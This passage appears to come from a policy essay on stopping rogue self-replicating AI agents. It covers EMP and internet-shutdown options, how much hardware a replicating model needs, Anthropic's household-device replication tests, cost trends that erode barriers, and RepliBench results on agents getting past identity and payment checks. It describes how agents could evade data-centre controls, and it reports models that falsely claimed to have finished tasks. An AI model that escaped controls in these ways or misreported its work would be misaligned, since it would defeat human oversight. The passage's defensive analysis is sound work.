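The hardest case for removal is an agent that has already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone, with global effect. He assumed that the agent posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, so that officials would tolerate a lot of collateral damage. He left out more local measures, such as cutting power to individual data centres, although he thought they would probably be critical to any overall strategy.

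The first response is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and large computing facilities might be especially well protected. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

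Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still enormously harmful, and it would probably be incomplete. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the internet's root name servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses, are headquartered in the United States, but a capable agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically shutting down the network would mean disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and would still leave private and satellite links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agent, and people would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

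Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are relatively more likely to work, but he calls them highly speculative. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue agent needed. Another would search for copies of the agent and delete them. If this second kind could use whole data centres, it might outmatch an agent that had to scavenge for machines. However, restrictions that kept it under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the agent, and without them it could become a second rogue agent.

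He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an agent that has spread globally, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore paramount. He doesn't compare methods of prevention, so the study isn't an endorsement of chip controls or identity checks, but it weakens the case for waiting and cleaning up afterwards. A barrier that kept rogue agents out of data centres would also preserve the hunter's main advantage.

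### Making essential services harder to disrupt

If some agents will survive whatever governments do, it makes sense to limit the harm they can cause. A hospital that can admit patients on paper, or a water company whose staff can work the pumps by hand, can cope with an attack that would otherwise close it. A hospital that needs a separate back-up system has to install it before an attack begins. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he argues, governments need to invest in resilience immediately, so that the AI has fewer systems it can attack.

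Resilience doesn't depend on predicting how quickly AI will improve. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, another RAND study, recommend preparing to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that even an AI far more intelligent than people would be bound by the limits of computation and physics, so engineers can design defences against it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to their work, points out that such defences would also help against people who use an obedient AI to attack others. Identity checks are much weaker against these attackers, who may be willing to verify themselves with their own passports.

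The drawback of resilience is that it needs work at every hospital, bank and water company that matters, whereas a chip control might need the cooperation of a few manufacturers. Resilience also leaves the agent running, so a service that survives one attack still has to survive the next.

### Four questions of fact

The two kinds of sceptic and the barriers' supporters disagree partly about values, such as how much privacy to give up for protection against an uncertain danger. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on four questions of fact.

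How far these barriers can be relied on depends first on how much hardware a dangerous copy needs. Thickstun's confidence depends on it needing a large data centre, and the argument from diffusion gets stronger as the requirement approaches a home computer. The second factor is how long a barrier would last as computing gets cheaper. Ten years would give governments time to repair devices and prepare essential services, but six months might not be enough to hire the first inspector. The third is how well checks on identity, payment and access work against agents that are trying to get past them. The last is how much of the world's computing would belong to countries and companies that took part, and how many copies the rest could support.

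## How much hardware a replicating agent needs

Checks at data centres and controls on AI chips can stop a rogue agent only if it needs that hardware, so neither can stop an agent whose model runs on a gaming computer.

### Fitting a model into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in its memory. The space they take up is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

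Developers often publish weights with 16 bits per parameter, but anyone can *quantise* the model, which means rounding the weights so that each takes fewer bits. At 4 bits the file is a quarter of the size, and the model is usually only slightly less accurate.

A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 15 billion bytes, or 15 gigabytes (GB). A good home computer can hold that, for example on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At the same precision, a model with one trillion parameters takes 500 GB. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need seven chips. The largest models are probably bigger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, gives an estimate of more than five trillion parameters for some frontier models. At 4 bits, such a model would need at least 2,500 GB, or 32 H100s.

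These figures are minimums. A model also needs *working memory* for the text it is processing, and an agent reading long error messages needs more of it than a chatbot answering a short question. Seven H100s running the trillion-parameter model would leave 60 GB for this. Quantised files tend to be larger than the rule predicts, because they usually keep some numbers at higher precision. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, used a one-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The rule gives 500 MB, but his file was 768 MB.

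By this rule, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's test would take up about 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so it could fit on a home computer. It might run more slowly and less reliably on a gaming card than on the data-centre chip used in the test.

### Why speed matters

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow to be useful. To produce each token, the computer has to read all the parameters that the model uses for that token. Its top speed is therefore roughly

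tokens per second = gigabytes the memory can deliver per second / gigabytes the model uses per token

AI chips are expensive partly because their memory is very fast. *Mixture-of-experts* models run better on slow memory than other models do because they use only some of their parameters for each token, but the computer still has to hold all of them.

*Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes running Google's Gemma 4 26B on an old storage server that cost less than $300 and has no AI chip. The model has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. It generated 5.2 tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads, and processed input at about 16 tokens a second. At the 8 bits per parameter that Findley chose, the server read roughly 21 GB a second from memory. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the same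 memory speed would have given only 0.8 tokens a second.

Some much larger models might also run without AI chips. A server with 600 GB of ordinary memory could hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. If the model used 30 billion parameters per token and the memory delivered 150 GB a second, the server could generate at most ten tokens a second. That is too slow for a company with thousands of customers, but it may be enough for one rogue agent. Controls on AI chips would not cover this server. A data-centre operator could find the agent, but only if the server was in a data centre and the operator also checked machines without AI chips.

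### What Anthropic's researchers tested

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic published the most direct study so far of whether an AI agent could spread without data-centre hardware. They tested parts of the problem separately.

According to *Claude团队又搞事*, a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, a small model with nine billion parameters was tested on whether it could install and run a different model, with eight billion parameters, on unfamiliar machines. It succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The machines it tried included Macs, a gaming computer and a small board for robotics projects. The agent read the error messages and installed missing software by itself. By contrast, an ordinary *worm*, a malicious program that copies itself between computers, usually fails on a device its author didn't prepare for.

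The researchers also let the small model leave notes for later copies of itself. The first generation completed the installation task in 45% of attempts. Later generations, which could read about earlier mistakes, succeeded in 61–84% without any retraining. 量子位 reports that giving the small model access to Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser didn't help, because the small model couldn't produce useful questions when it got stuck.

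Another experiment measured how fast the model that Findley used would run on very cheap devices. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model, so the researchers split it across all 15 by hand. It produced 0.39 tokens a second. Each token had to pass through every box in turn, so adding more boxes in this way would make room for a bigger model but would not increase the speed. Findley's old server was 13 times faster and cost less than half as much as the 15 boxes together.

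In the last experiment, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall to imitate Android devices, and put an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did this on all eight machines in 4 of 5 trials and on seven in the remaining trial. No other open-weight model they tested completed the whole process. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%.

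The smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. This is expected because small error rates compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete a 50-step job in about 8% of attempts (0.95⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it will succeed in 61% of attempts.

### A day's work on television boxes

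At 0.39 tokens a second, the television boxes would produce about 33,700 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 English words. A data-centre system running at 1,000 tokens a second would produce as many in 34 seconds.

How much an agent could do with 33,700 tokens depends on how much it writes at each step. Suppose it writes 300 tokens of reasoning and commands, then reads 1,000 tokens of output. If the boxes read about three times as fast as they write, as Findley's server does, each step would take about 27 minutes and the agent could complete 53 a day. If it wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each command, as models often do on hard problems, it could complete only 14 a day.

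A 50-step installation would therefore take between one day and three and a half days. Zhou and Freeman similarly expect such copies to take days to double in number. An agent that failed near the end could lose a day or more of work. Agents this slow would also struggle with tasks that require quick responses, such as using a website that logs users out after 15 minutes. On Findley's server, the same installation with short reasoning would take about 100 minutes.

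The 15 boxes in the experiment were all on one local network, but few homes contain that many. A real copy would probably have to link boxes in different homes, and unless it kept spares, it would stop working whenever somebody unplugged one. If each box were available 99% of the time, all 15 would be available at once only 86% of the time.

### Which criticisms hold up

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its headline suggested. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's main objections were that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the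 AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

The missing login is a real weakness, but Zhou and Freeman had disclosed it themselves and called their result an upper bound on real-world success. The "4 of 5" figure is therefore not a prediction of what would happen outside the laboratory. The weakness matters less for hardware, because ordinary criminals already take over huge numbers of these devices. At its peak, the Kimwolf botnet had infected more than two million, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems, which is plainly right about the hijacking of household devices. The new claim is that the hijacked devices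 could also run the model that plans the next hijacking.

Kurtzer's point about instructions is true but doesn't count for much, because this study, like Palisade's, measured capability and not propensity.

The most serious problem, which the researchers also disclosed, is that the emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the worm from spreading. Zhou and Freeman warn that people would struggle to stop a replicator spread across household devices because turning off any single machine wouldn't end it, but their test doesn't provide evidence for this, since its worm did depend on one machine. The copies that GLM-5.2 installed were of an eight-billion-parameter model, which presumably couldn't have carried on alone, since none of the small open-weight models in the test completed the process.

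The experiments also did not show a model that could both spread itself and run on the machines it reached. People had installed the model that ran on cheap television boxes, and GLM-5.2, which spread from machine to machine, needed better hardware than the machines it spread to. The researchers acknowledge this in a line that Saxton quotes: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Kurtzer is therefore right that nobody has shown an AI model spreading by itself across household devices, but he goes too far if he means the study found nothing. It showed that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model, though slowly, and that a small model can often set up inference on machines it hasn't seen before. Nobody has yet demonstrated a model that is both small enough for the hardware and reliable enough to do the whole job.

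### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They expect replicators built on small models to become possible "soon after" that date, which is later than some of the coverage implied.

One way to check the forecast is to repeat the eight-machine test with newer small models. If one of them reached all eight machines in most trials, the forecast would be correct, even if the model still ran on a separate server. A more informative test would run the model on the same kind of device it was spreading to, with no outside help.

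On 20 October, Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls his lights, which has 4 GB of memory. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. We can't judge the forecast from one informal test of a model 30 times smaller than the forecast's limit. But the test does illustrate how unreliable a model that fits easily on a very cheap device can be, even at a simple job.

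If the forecast comes true, television boxes will still be awkward hosts. A model with 30 billion parameters needs at least 15 GB of memory, so each copy would have to be split across four boxes, and in practice more, because the boxes also need memory for their own software. Gaming computers are a greater worry because one could hold the whole model and run it many times faster.

### Small enough to hide, or able enough to do great harm

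An agent that wants to avoid data-centre checks and chip controls has to use a smaller model, and smaller models are generally less capable.

| Parameters | Minimum memory at 4 bits | What could hold it | Reach of data-centre and chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | A very cheap single-board computer | None |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A good home computer, or several television boxes | Little |
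| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven 80 GB chips, or a server with a lot of ordinary memory | Good if it uses AI chips; otherwise only where data-centre operators check all their machines |
| 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | 32 chips of 80 GB | Good, except on hardware that the controls don't cover |

An agent that hides on household devices also loses most of its computing power. 量子位 reports the study's calculation for a botnet the size of Kimwolf. Two million devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model from the television-box experiment and produce 80,000 tokens a second in total, about as many as 40 H100 chips. At the speed the researchers measured, the total would be only around 52,000 tokens a second, about the output of 26 chips.

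On these figures, an operator that finds a rogue agent on five ordinary eight-chip servers and shuts it out removes as much computing power as cleaning up two million television boxes would. This is a strong argument for data-centre checks even if agents can survive elsewhere, because without the checks an agent could use the more powerful data-centre machines.

Computing power is an incomplete measure of danger, though. Two million hijacked devices can knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and criminals carried out such attacks long before language models existed. A small model might also be good enough to steal passwords from people who reuse them, but finding new flaws in widely used software, or coordinating an attack on hospitals in several countries, presumably needs a more capable model. The trade-off between size and ability therefore protects more against the catastrophe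 Amodei describes than against a persistent nuisance, which could still do a lot of damage.

An agent might avoid part of the trade-off by using models of different sizes. A few copies of a large model could make the difficult decisions while thousands of small ones did routine work on household devices. Zhou and Freeman's worm was organised rather like this, with GLM-5.2 directing it from its own server. This reliance on a larger model is the critics' best objection to the study, but it is also a good argument for data-centre checks. As long as the spread depends on a larger model, investigators can look for that model and switch it off. The small copies might survive, but they would be much less able to adapt when people started removing them.

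Small copies that run without a larger model call for other defences. According to 量子位, the defences in the study include watching for household devices that suddenly send several gigabytes of data. An eight-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up at least 4 GB, which would take about 53 minutes to send over a connection that uploads 10 megabits a second. Television boxes receive that much data whenever somebody streams a long film, but they rarely send it. If each copy downloaded the weights from a public website instead, there would be no unusual upload to detect, and the website would be better placed than the internet provider to notice a surge of downloads by television boxes. Britain has banned weak default passwords on internet-connected devices, which makes them harder to take over.

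These defences don't have to catch every copy, because the population shrinks whenever removals outpace new copies. Slow copying makes this easier, since a copy that needs three days to produce another has to stay undetected for at least that long.

Data-centre and chip controls currently cover the hardware that the most capable agents need, but not all the hardware that less capable agents can use. These controls would be much less useful if a model that fits in 15 GB could do what now requires a model many times larger.

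## How long a barrier lasts as computing gets cheaper

Forecasts that home computers will soon do the work of data centres often conflate three trends: chips do more computation per dollar, better algorithms need less computation for the same result, and new small models match older large ones. These trends move at different speeds, and one may weaken a barrier that the others barely affect.

### Chips, algorithms and small models

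Hardware improves the most slowly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research by Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, showing that the computation AI chips perform per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Chips that work with less precise numbers gained up to another tenfold, but designers can't keep reducing precision indefinitely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives a similar rate for hardware. It reports that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as compute has. On a logarithmic scale, that implies compute gets about 1.5-fold cheaper each year.

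Algorithms improve faster than hardware. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, better techniques and data make a model of a given ability about three times cheaper to develop each year. In image recognition, Pilz and colleagues cite a halving of the required computation every nine months, or a 2.5-fold reduction each year. Multiplied by the hardware gains, this should have cut the cost of training an image classifier about 3.5-fold a year, or 150-fold over four years. The actual cost of reaching 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold drop.

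Estimates for language models are much less settled. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, gives a rate twenty times Epoch AI's, and commenters disputed it.

Both trends matter most to people who train models. A rogue agent runs a model that somebody else has already trained, so it benefits more from small models catching up with large ones. In 2025, Epoch AI compared open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the *frontier*, the most capable models of the time. It used four measures, including a science exam and a ranking based on people's votes. Models that could run on an Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

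At least one practitioner expects a longer lag. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), which runs a conference for developers, Ahmad Osman made what he called a conservative forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 is the open-weight model that spread across eight machines in Anthropic's study. Zhou and Freeman forecast a date one year earlier for a model of similar size, but only for the task of spreading between machines. A small model could well match a large one at a single task before it matches it in general.

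### The 13-fold estimate

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, combined all these trends by tracking the lowest price customers would pay, at successive dates since 2023, to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

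Rates vary widely around the average. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of reaching a given score falls 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score is first achieved, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors and better technology bring the price down. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI inference price trends*, found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

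The estimated rate of decline also depends on how it is calculated. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fits three kinds of trend line to the same results from one coding benchmark. The slowest implies that costs fall 31-fold each year, and the fastest more than 3,000-fold.

Other researchers estimate that prices fall much more slowly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which follows prices up to October 2026, puts the fall at about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices and found that the price per token for a given level of ability fell by only about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026.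 The estimate ranged from 29% to 59% depending on how Zhu handled errors in the benchmark scores.

These results may be compatible. Roodman followed the cheapest model that could reach each score, while Zhu measured prices across the market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. Roodman's approach is closer to the situation of an agent that can pick its own model. Zhu also measured the price per token, while Roodman measured the price per answer, and a new model may need fewer tokens to reach the same answer.

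### Working out the time

Let *F* be the factor by which a cost must fall before a barrier stops working, and *r* the factor by which it falls each year. The barrier then lasts

T = log F / log r

years. Suppose a barrier depends on agents being unable to afford computers, and would fail after a 100-fold fall. An agent that now needs two rented H100 chips, at $3,600–5,800 a month, could then run for $36–58, about the price of a phone contract. At 13-fold a year this takes log 100 / log 13, or about 1.8 years. If only hardware improved, at an illustrative 1.4-fold a year, it would take about 13.7 years.

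| What falls | Fall each year | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a newly achieved benchmark score, if the initial rate lasted | 75-fold | 1.1 years |
| Cost of a benchmark score, on average | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Cost of a benchmark score, lower estimate | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0–2.9 years |
| Cost of a benchmark score first achieved two years ago | 4.7-fold | 3.0 years |
| Price per token across the market, adjusted for ability | 1.7- to 3.3-fold | 3.8–9.0 years |
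| Cost of computation, hardware alone | 1.4-fold | 13.7 years |

Because the formula uses logarithms, making a barrier higher adds surprisingly little time. If the cost had to fall 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold, the barrier would last only 11 months longer at the 13-fold rate, but nearly seven years longer at the hardware rate. A barrier that only better hardware can erode is therefore much more useful to a government than one that a better model can get around.

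Computing could get much cheaper before slow-moving policies take effect. Chip metering might need five and a half to eight years to become widespread, and in that time costs would fall 100-fold in every row of the table except the last two. Even a law for cloud companies would come after the 1.8 years had run out if it took two years to pass.

The formula also ignores how unevenly prices fall. Zhu found that half the total decline came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 arrived, while the prices of existing models hardly moved. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026. A barrier with a calculated life of two years could therefore lose most of its value in the month when somebody publishes a good small model.

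### Why a cheap answer isn't a cheap agent

A benchmark question usually takes one attempt, and a wrong answer does no harm. An agent setting up a copy of itself has to get a long series of steps right, so what matters is the cost of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a large model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a small model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds once in 200 attempts. Both cost $20 per success. But the small model fails 199 times for each success, and if each failure leaves a trace on somebody's server, an agent using it is much more likely to get caught.

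High scores don't guarantee good work on longer tasks either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of ability.

Attempts to price whole tasks have produced contradictory results. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reported in August 2026 that the cost per task at a given level of ability had fallen about 30-fold in a year. Zhu could not establish that it had fallen, partly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Zhu's data covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's study, so they can't refute the 13-fold estimate. The 30-fold figure comes from a fixed set of test tasks in which nobody was trying to remove the model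 from the machine.

Prices are also an unreliable guide to when a model will fit on a home computer, because a mixture-of-experts design makes a model cheaper to run without reducing the memory it needs. A trillion-parameter model that used only 30 billion parameters per token would need 33 times less computation than one that used them all, but both would take up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

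A large company also has financial advantages that an agent running its own copy on a stolen computer lacks. It can read the weights from memory once and use them to work on many customers' requests together. It may sell below cost too. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors' money lets AI companies make significant losses, so part of the fall in prices could be a subsidy.

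Price trends are therefore a fair guide to how long an agent will struggle to pay for a commercial model, but a poor guide to how long it will need a data centre. The lag of 6 to 12 months on a gaming card is a better guide to that, although it also comes from benchmarks. It suggests that the hardware barrier around a particular ability could last less than the 1.8 years given by the price formula.

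### Why the biggest computer owners stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs have two effects at once. Money buys computation, and algorithms turn computation into performance. In symbols,

performance = A(H(investment))

where *H* stands for what the hardware delivers per dollar and *A* for what the algorithms make of it. When either improves, people can reach an old level of performance with less money. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The same improvement lets everyone get more performance from the money they already spend, which they call the *performance effect*.

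Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and a university laboratory spends $1 million. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, a given result gets about 4.2-fold cheaper each year. The laboratory can match the company's present model after 4.8 years (log 1,000 / log 4.2). By then the company's $1 billion has also become 1,000 times more effective, so the laboratory has gained access to a dangerous ability without narrowing the company's lead.

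Leading AI developers also spend more on compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020.

Developers can shorten this delay by giving their models away. Pilz and colleagues accept that publishing the weights irreversibly lets everyone else skip the cost of training. The laboratory then waits months instead of 4.8 years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

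The gap is wider on hacking, which matters more for replication. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on an index of cybersecurity ability and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. An open-weight model small enough to run on a gaming card can't score higher than the best open-weight model of any size, so it must be at least that far behind on this index.

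These gaps can widen or narrow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between open and closed models briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is useful only for models of a particular era. Once both kinds of model get nearly full marks on an old test, their scores no longer show how much they differ.

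### Can defenders' lead replace the barrier?

A six-month lead in hacking ability could be valuable. If the developer of a frontier model uses it to search widely used software for flaws, and the software's owners repair them, those flaws will be gone by the time an open-weight model can find them. Agents could then find it hard to break into new computers even if they already had plenty.

Defenders also have far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The botnet of two million household devices in the previous section had the inference power of about 40 H100s. Pilz and colleagues point out that this advantage can persist even when the defenders' models are hardly better than the attackers', because defenders can run many more copies.

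The lead is no help, however, when an attack needs little skill. Pilz and colleagues discuss *performance ceilings*, where a better model brings almost no further benefit and followers catch up. Logging in to a television box with its factory password is so simple that a frontier model can't do it any better than a small one, and finding the weakness sooner is useless if nobody will change the password.

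Repairs can also take longer than frontier models' lead over open-weight models lasts. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind and a water company needs three years to replace a faulty control system. Even if a frontier model finds the flaw on its first day, agents running on open-weight models will be able to exploit it for two and a half years. Pilz and colleagues call areas where attack is inherently easier than defence *offence-dominant* and recommend that governments respond to them early. Their main example is biotechnology, but old equipment that is hard to update has a similar problem.

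It would be worse if the defenders couldn't trust their own model. If the most capable models are hard to control, a developer would be reckless to run one on other people's networks, even to hunt for rogue agents. A careful developer might hold back its best model until it was safe, giving less careful competitors time to catch up. Pilz and colleagues see this as a reason to consider limiting the spread of such models, since defence may not be available.

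Finally, the lead helps only if someone uses it to prepare defences. Companies earn little by protecting people who aren't their customers, so Pilz and colleagues expect that governments may have to pay for defensive tools. Defenders may also need legal permission to act inside sensitive networks. And developers have to tell others what their models can do early enough for them to prepare, but a company worried about competitors or its reputation may delay doing so.

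Together, these conditions most favour organisations with modern software and competent security staff, and least favour household devices and old public systems. Data-centre and chip controls also stop working first on cheap devices, so these devices most need the defenders' lead to make up for the lost barrier but benefit from it least.

### What could make barriers last longer

Memory may not keep getting cheaper as fast as computation. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. In November 2026, it introduced an index that rates chips for inference by their memory and connections as well as their speed. If a shortage doubled the price of the memory a model needs, a barrier that only hardware improvements could weaken would last about two years longer, assuming hardware improves 1.4-fold a year (log 2 / log 1.4). At the 13-fold rate, the delay would be about three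 months.

A chip shortage hinders agents that buy compute more than those that steal it. It might still make theft a little harder, since an owner who paid a high price for chips would probably keep them busy and notice sooner if something else was using them.

Models may also need more inference to do their best work. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's argument that if harder problems need more thinking, solving them stays expensive. Developers can spread the one-time cost of training over all their users, but somebody has to pay for inference on every use. Epoch AI replied that the inference cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a model that needed ten times as many tokens as its predecessor would, within 12 to 17 months, cost no more to run than its predecessor had.

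Competition can remove this cost even faster. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price per token of models that reason at length before answering was once up to 83 times that of other models. Within two quarters of that peak, it had fallen to about half that of the others, largely because of DeepSeek-R1.

Lower cloud prices don't make a slow computer faster, though, so longer reasoning would still hold back an agent running on television boxes. Ord's argument is stronger for agents hiding on weak hardware than for the customers he had in mind. It also depends on small models continuing to need long reasoning, which developers are working hard to shorten.

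### Lowering the threshold every year

Governments could respond to falling costs by tightening their rules. Suppose a dangerous model needs 64 AI chips to run, so a law requires identity checks on anyone who rents 64 or more. If the number of chips needed falls 4-fold a year (an invented rate), the threshold has to drop to 16 after one year, 4 after two and a single chip after three. The next step would be to check people who own gaming computers, but they don't rent those machines from a cloud company that could check their identity.

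Each reduction in the threshold brings more ordinary customers under the law. If the number of customers renting at least *n* chips is proportional to 1/*n*, a law that covers 1,000 customers at first will cover 64,000 after three years. Almost all the added customers will be small, and small customers are more likely than large companies to give up on a project because of the paperwork.

If officials review the threshold once a year, it has to start four times lower than initially necessary to still be low enough on the last day. With quarterly reviews, it has to start only 1.4 times lower, so fewer people face checks before there is a reason for them. But cloud companies would have to change their procedures four times a year, and because a legislature can't pass laws that often, it would have to let a regulator set the threshold within limits.

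A regulator could instead check only the largest users and raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising large users can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time", because those users are the first to reach new dangerous abilities. This approach places almost no burden on ordinary users, but it does nothing about the older models that a replicating agent can already download.

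Because progress comes in jumps, it would be better to tie rule changes to tests of models than to fixed dates. A regulator could regularly test whether the best models that fit on one gaming card can copy themselves without help, and tighten the rules on small rentals as the models get close to passing. Once a model passes, checking everyone who rents a single chip would do much less to stop an agent, since it could use a home computer instead. Checks on large rentals would still be worth keeping, because they deny an agent far more computing power than it could find in people's homes. A law could end the checks on small rentals at that stage, so that students, for example, would no longer have to show their passports to rent a chip.

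## Whether agents get past checks on identity, payment and access

Researchers have tested agents against parts of these barriers, mostly in simulations, and a few real incidents add to the evidence.

### RepliBench

The broadest test is *RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published in 2025. It has 20 families of tasks that roughly cover the four requirements described earlier. In one, the agent has to open an account with a cloud company that sends codes to the agent's simulated email address and phone. In another, it has to set up a copy of itself on a network of machines, and the copy then has to do the same.

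The institute scored seven leading models by *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. This is a generous measure. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

so a score of 50% needs a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. An agent that good would have a 19% chance of getting past a company that blocked applicants after three failures. A company that let it keep applying under new email addresses would eventually let it in.

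One task family tested whether agents could produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie that would fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system. Every model failed completely, often producing cards that were far too crude. The models were much better at renting a suitable machine or sending cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. The institute concluded that agents would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system unless people helped them.

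According to the paper, this result was unlikely to last because better image generators had come out after the tests. The failure is therefore weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Some of the other low scores may understate what the models could do. A few models refused tasks after detecting that they were in a simulation, and others reported finishing tasks they had never started.

The models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to steal weights that had realistic protection. *SOCK* (2025), a separate self-replication benchmark, found significant obstacles to persistent copying, including trouble retaining earlier information.

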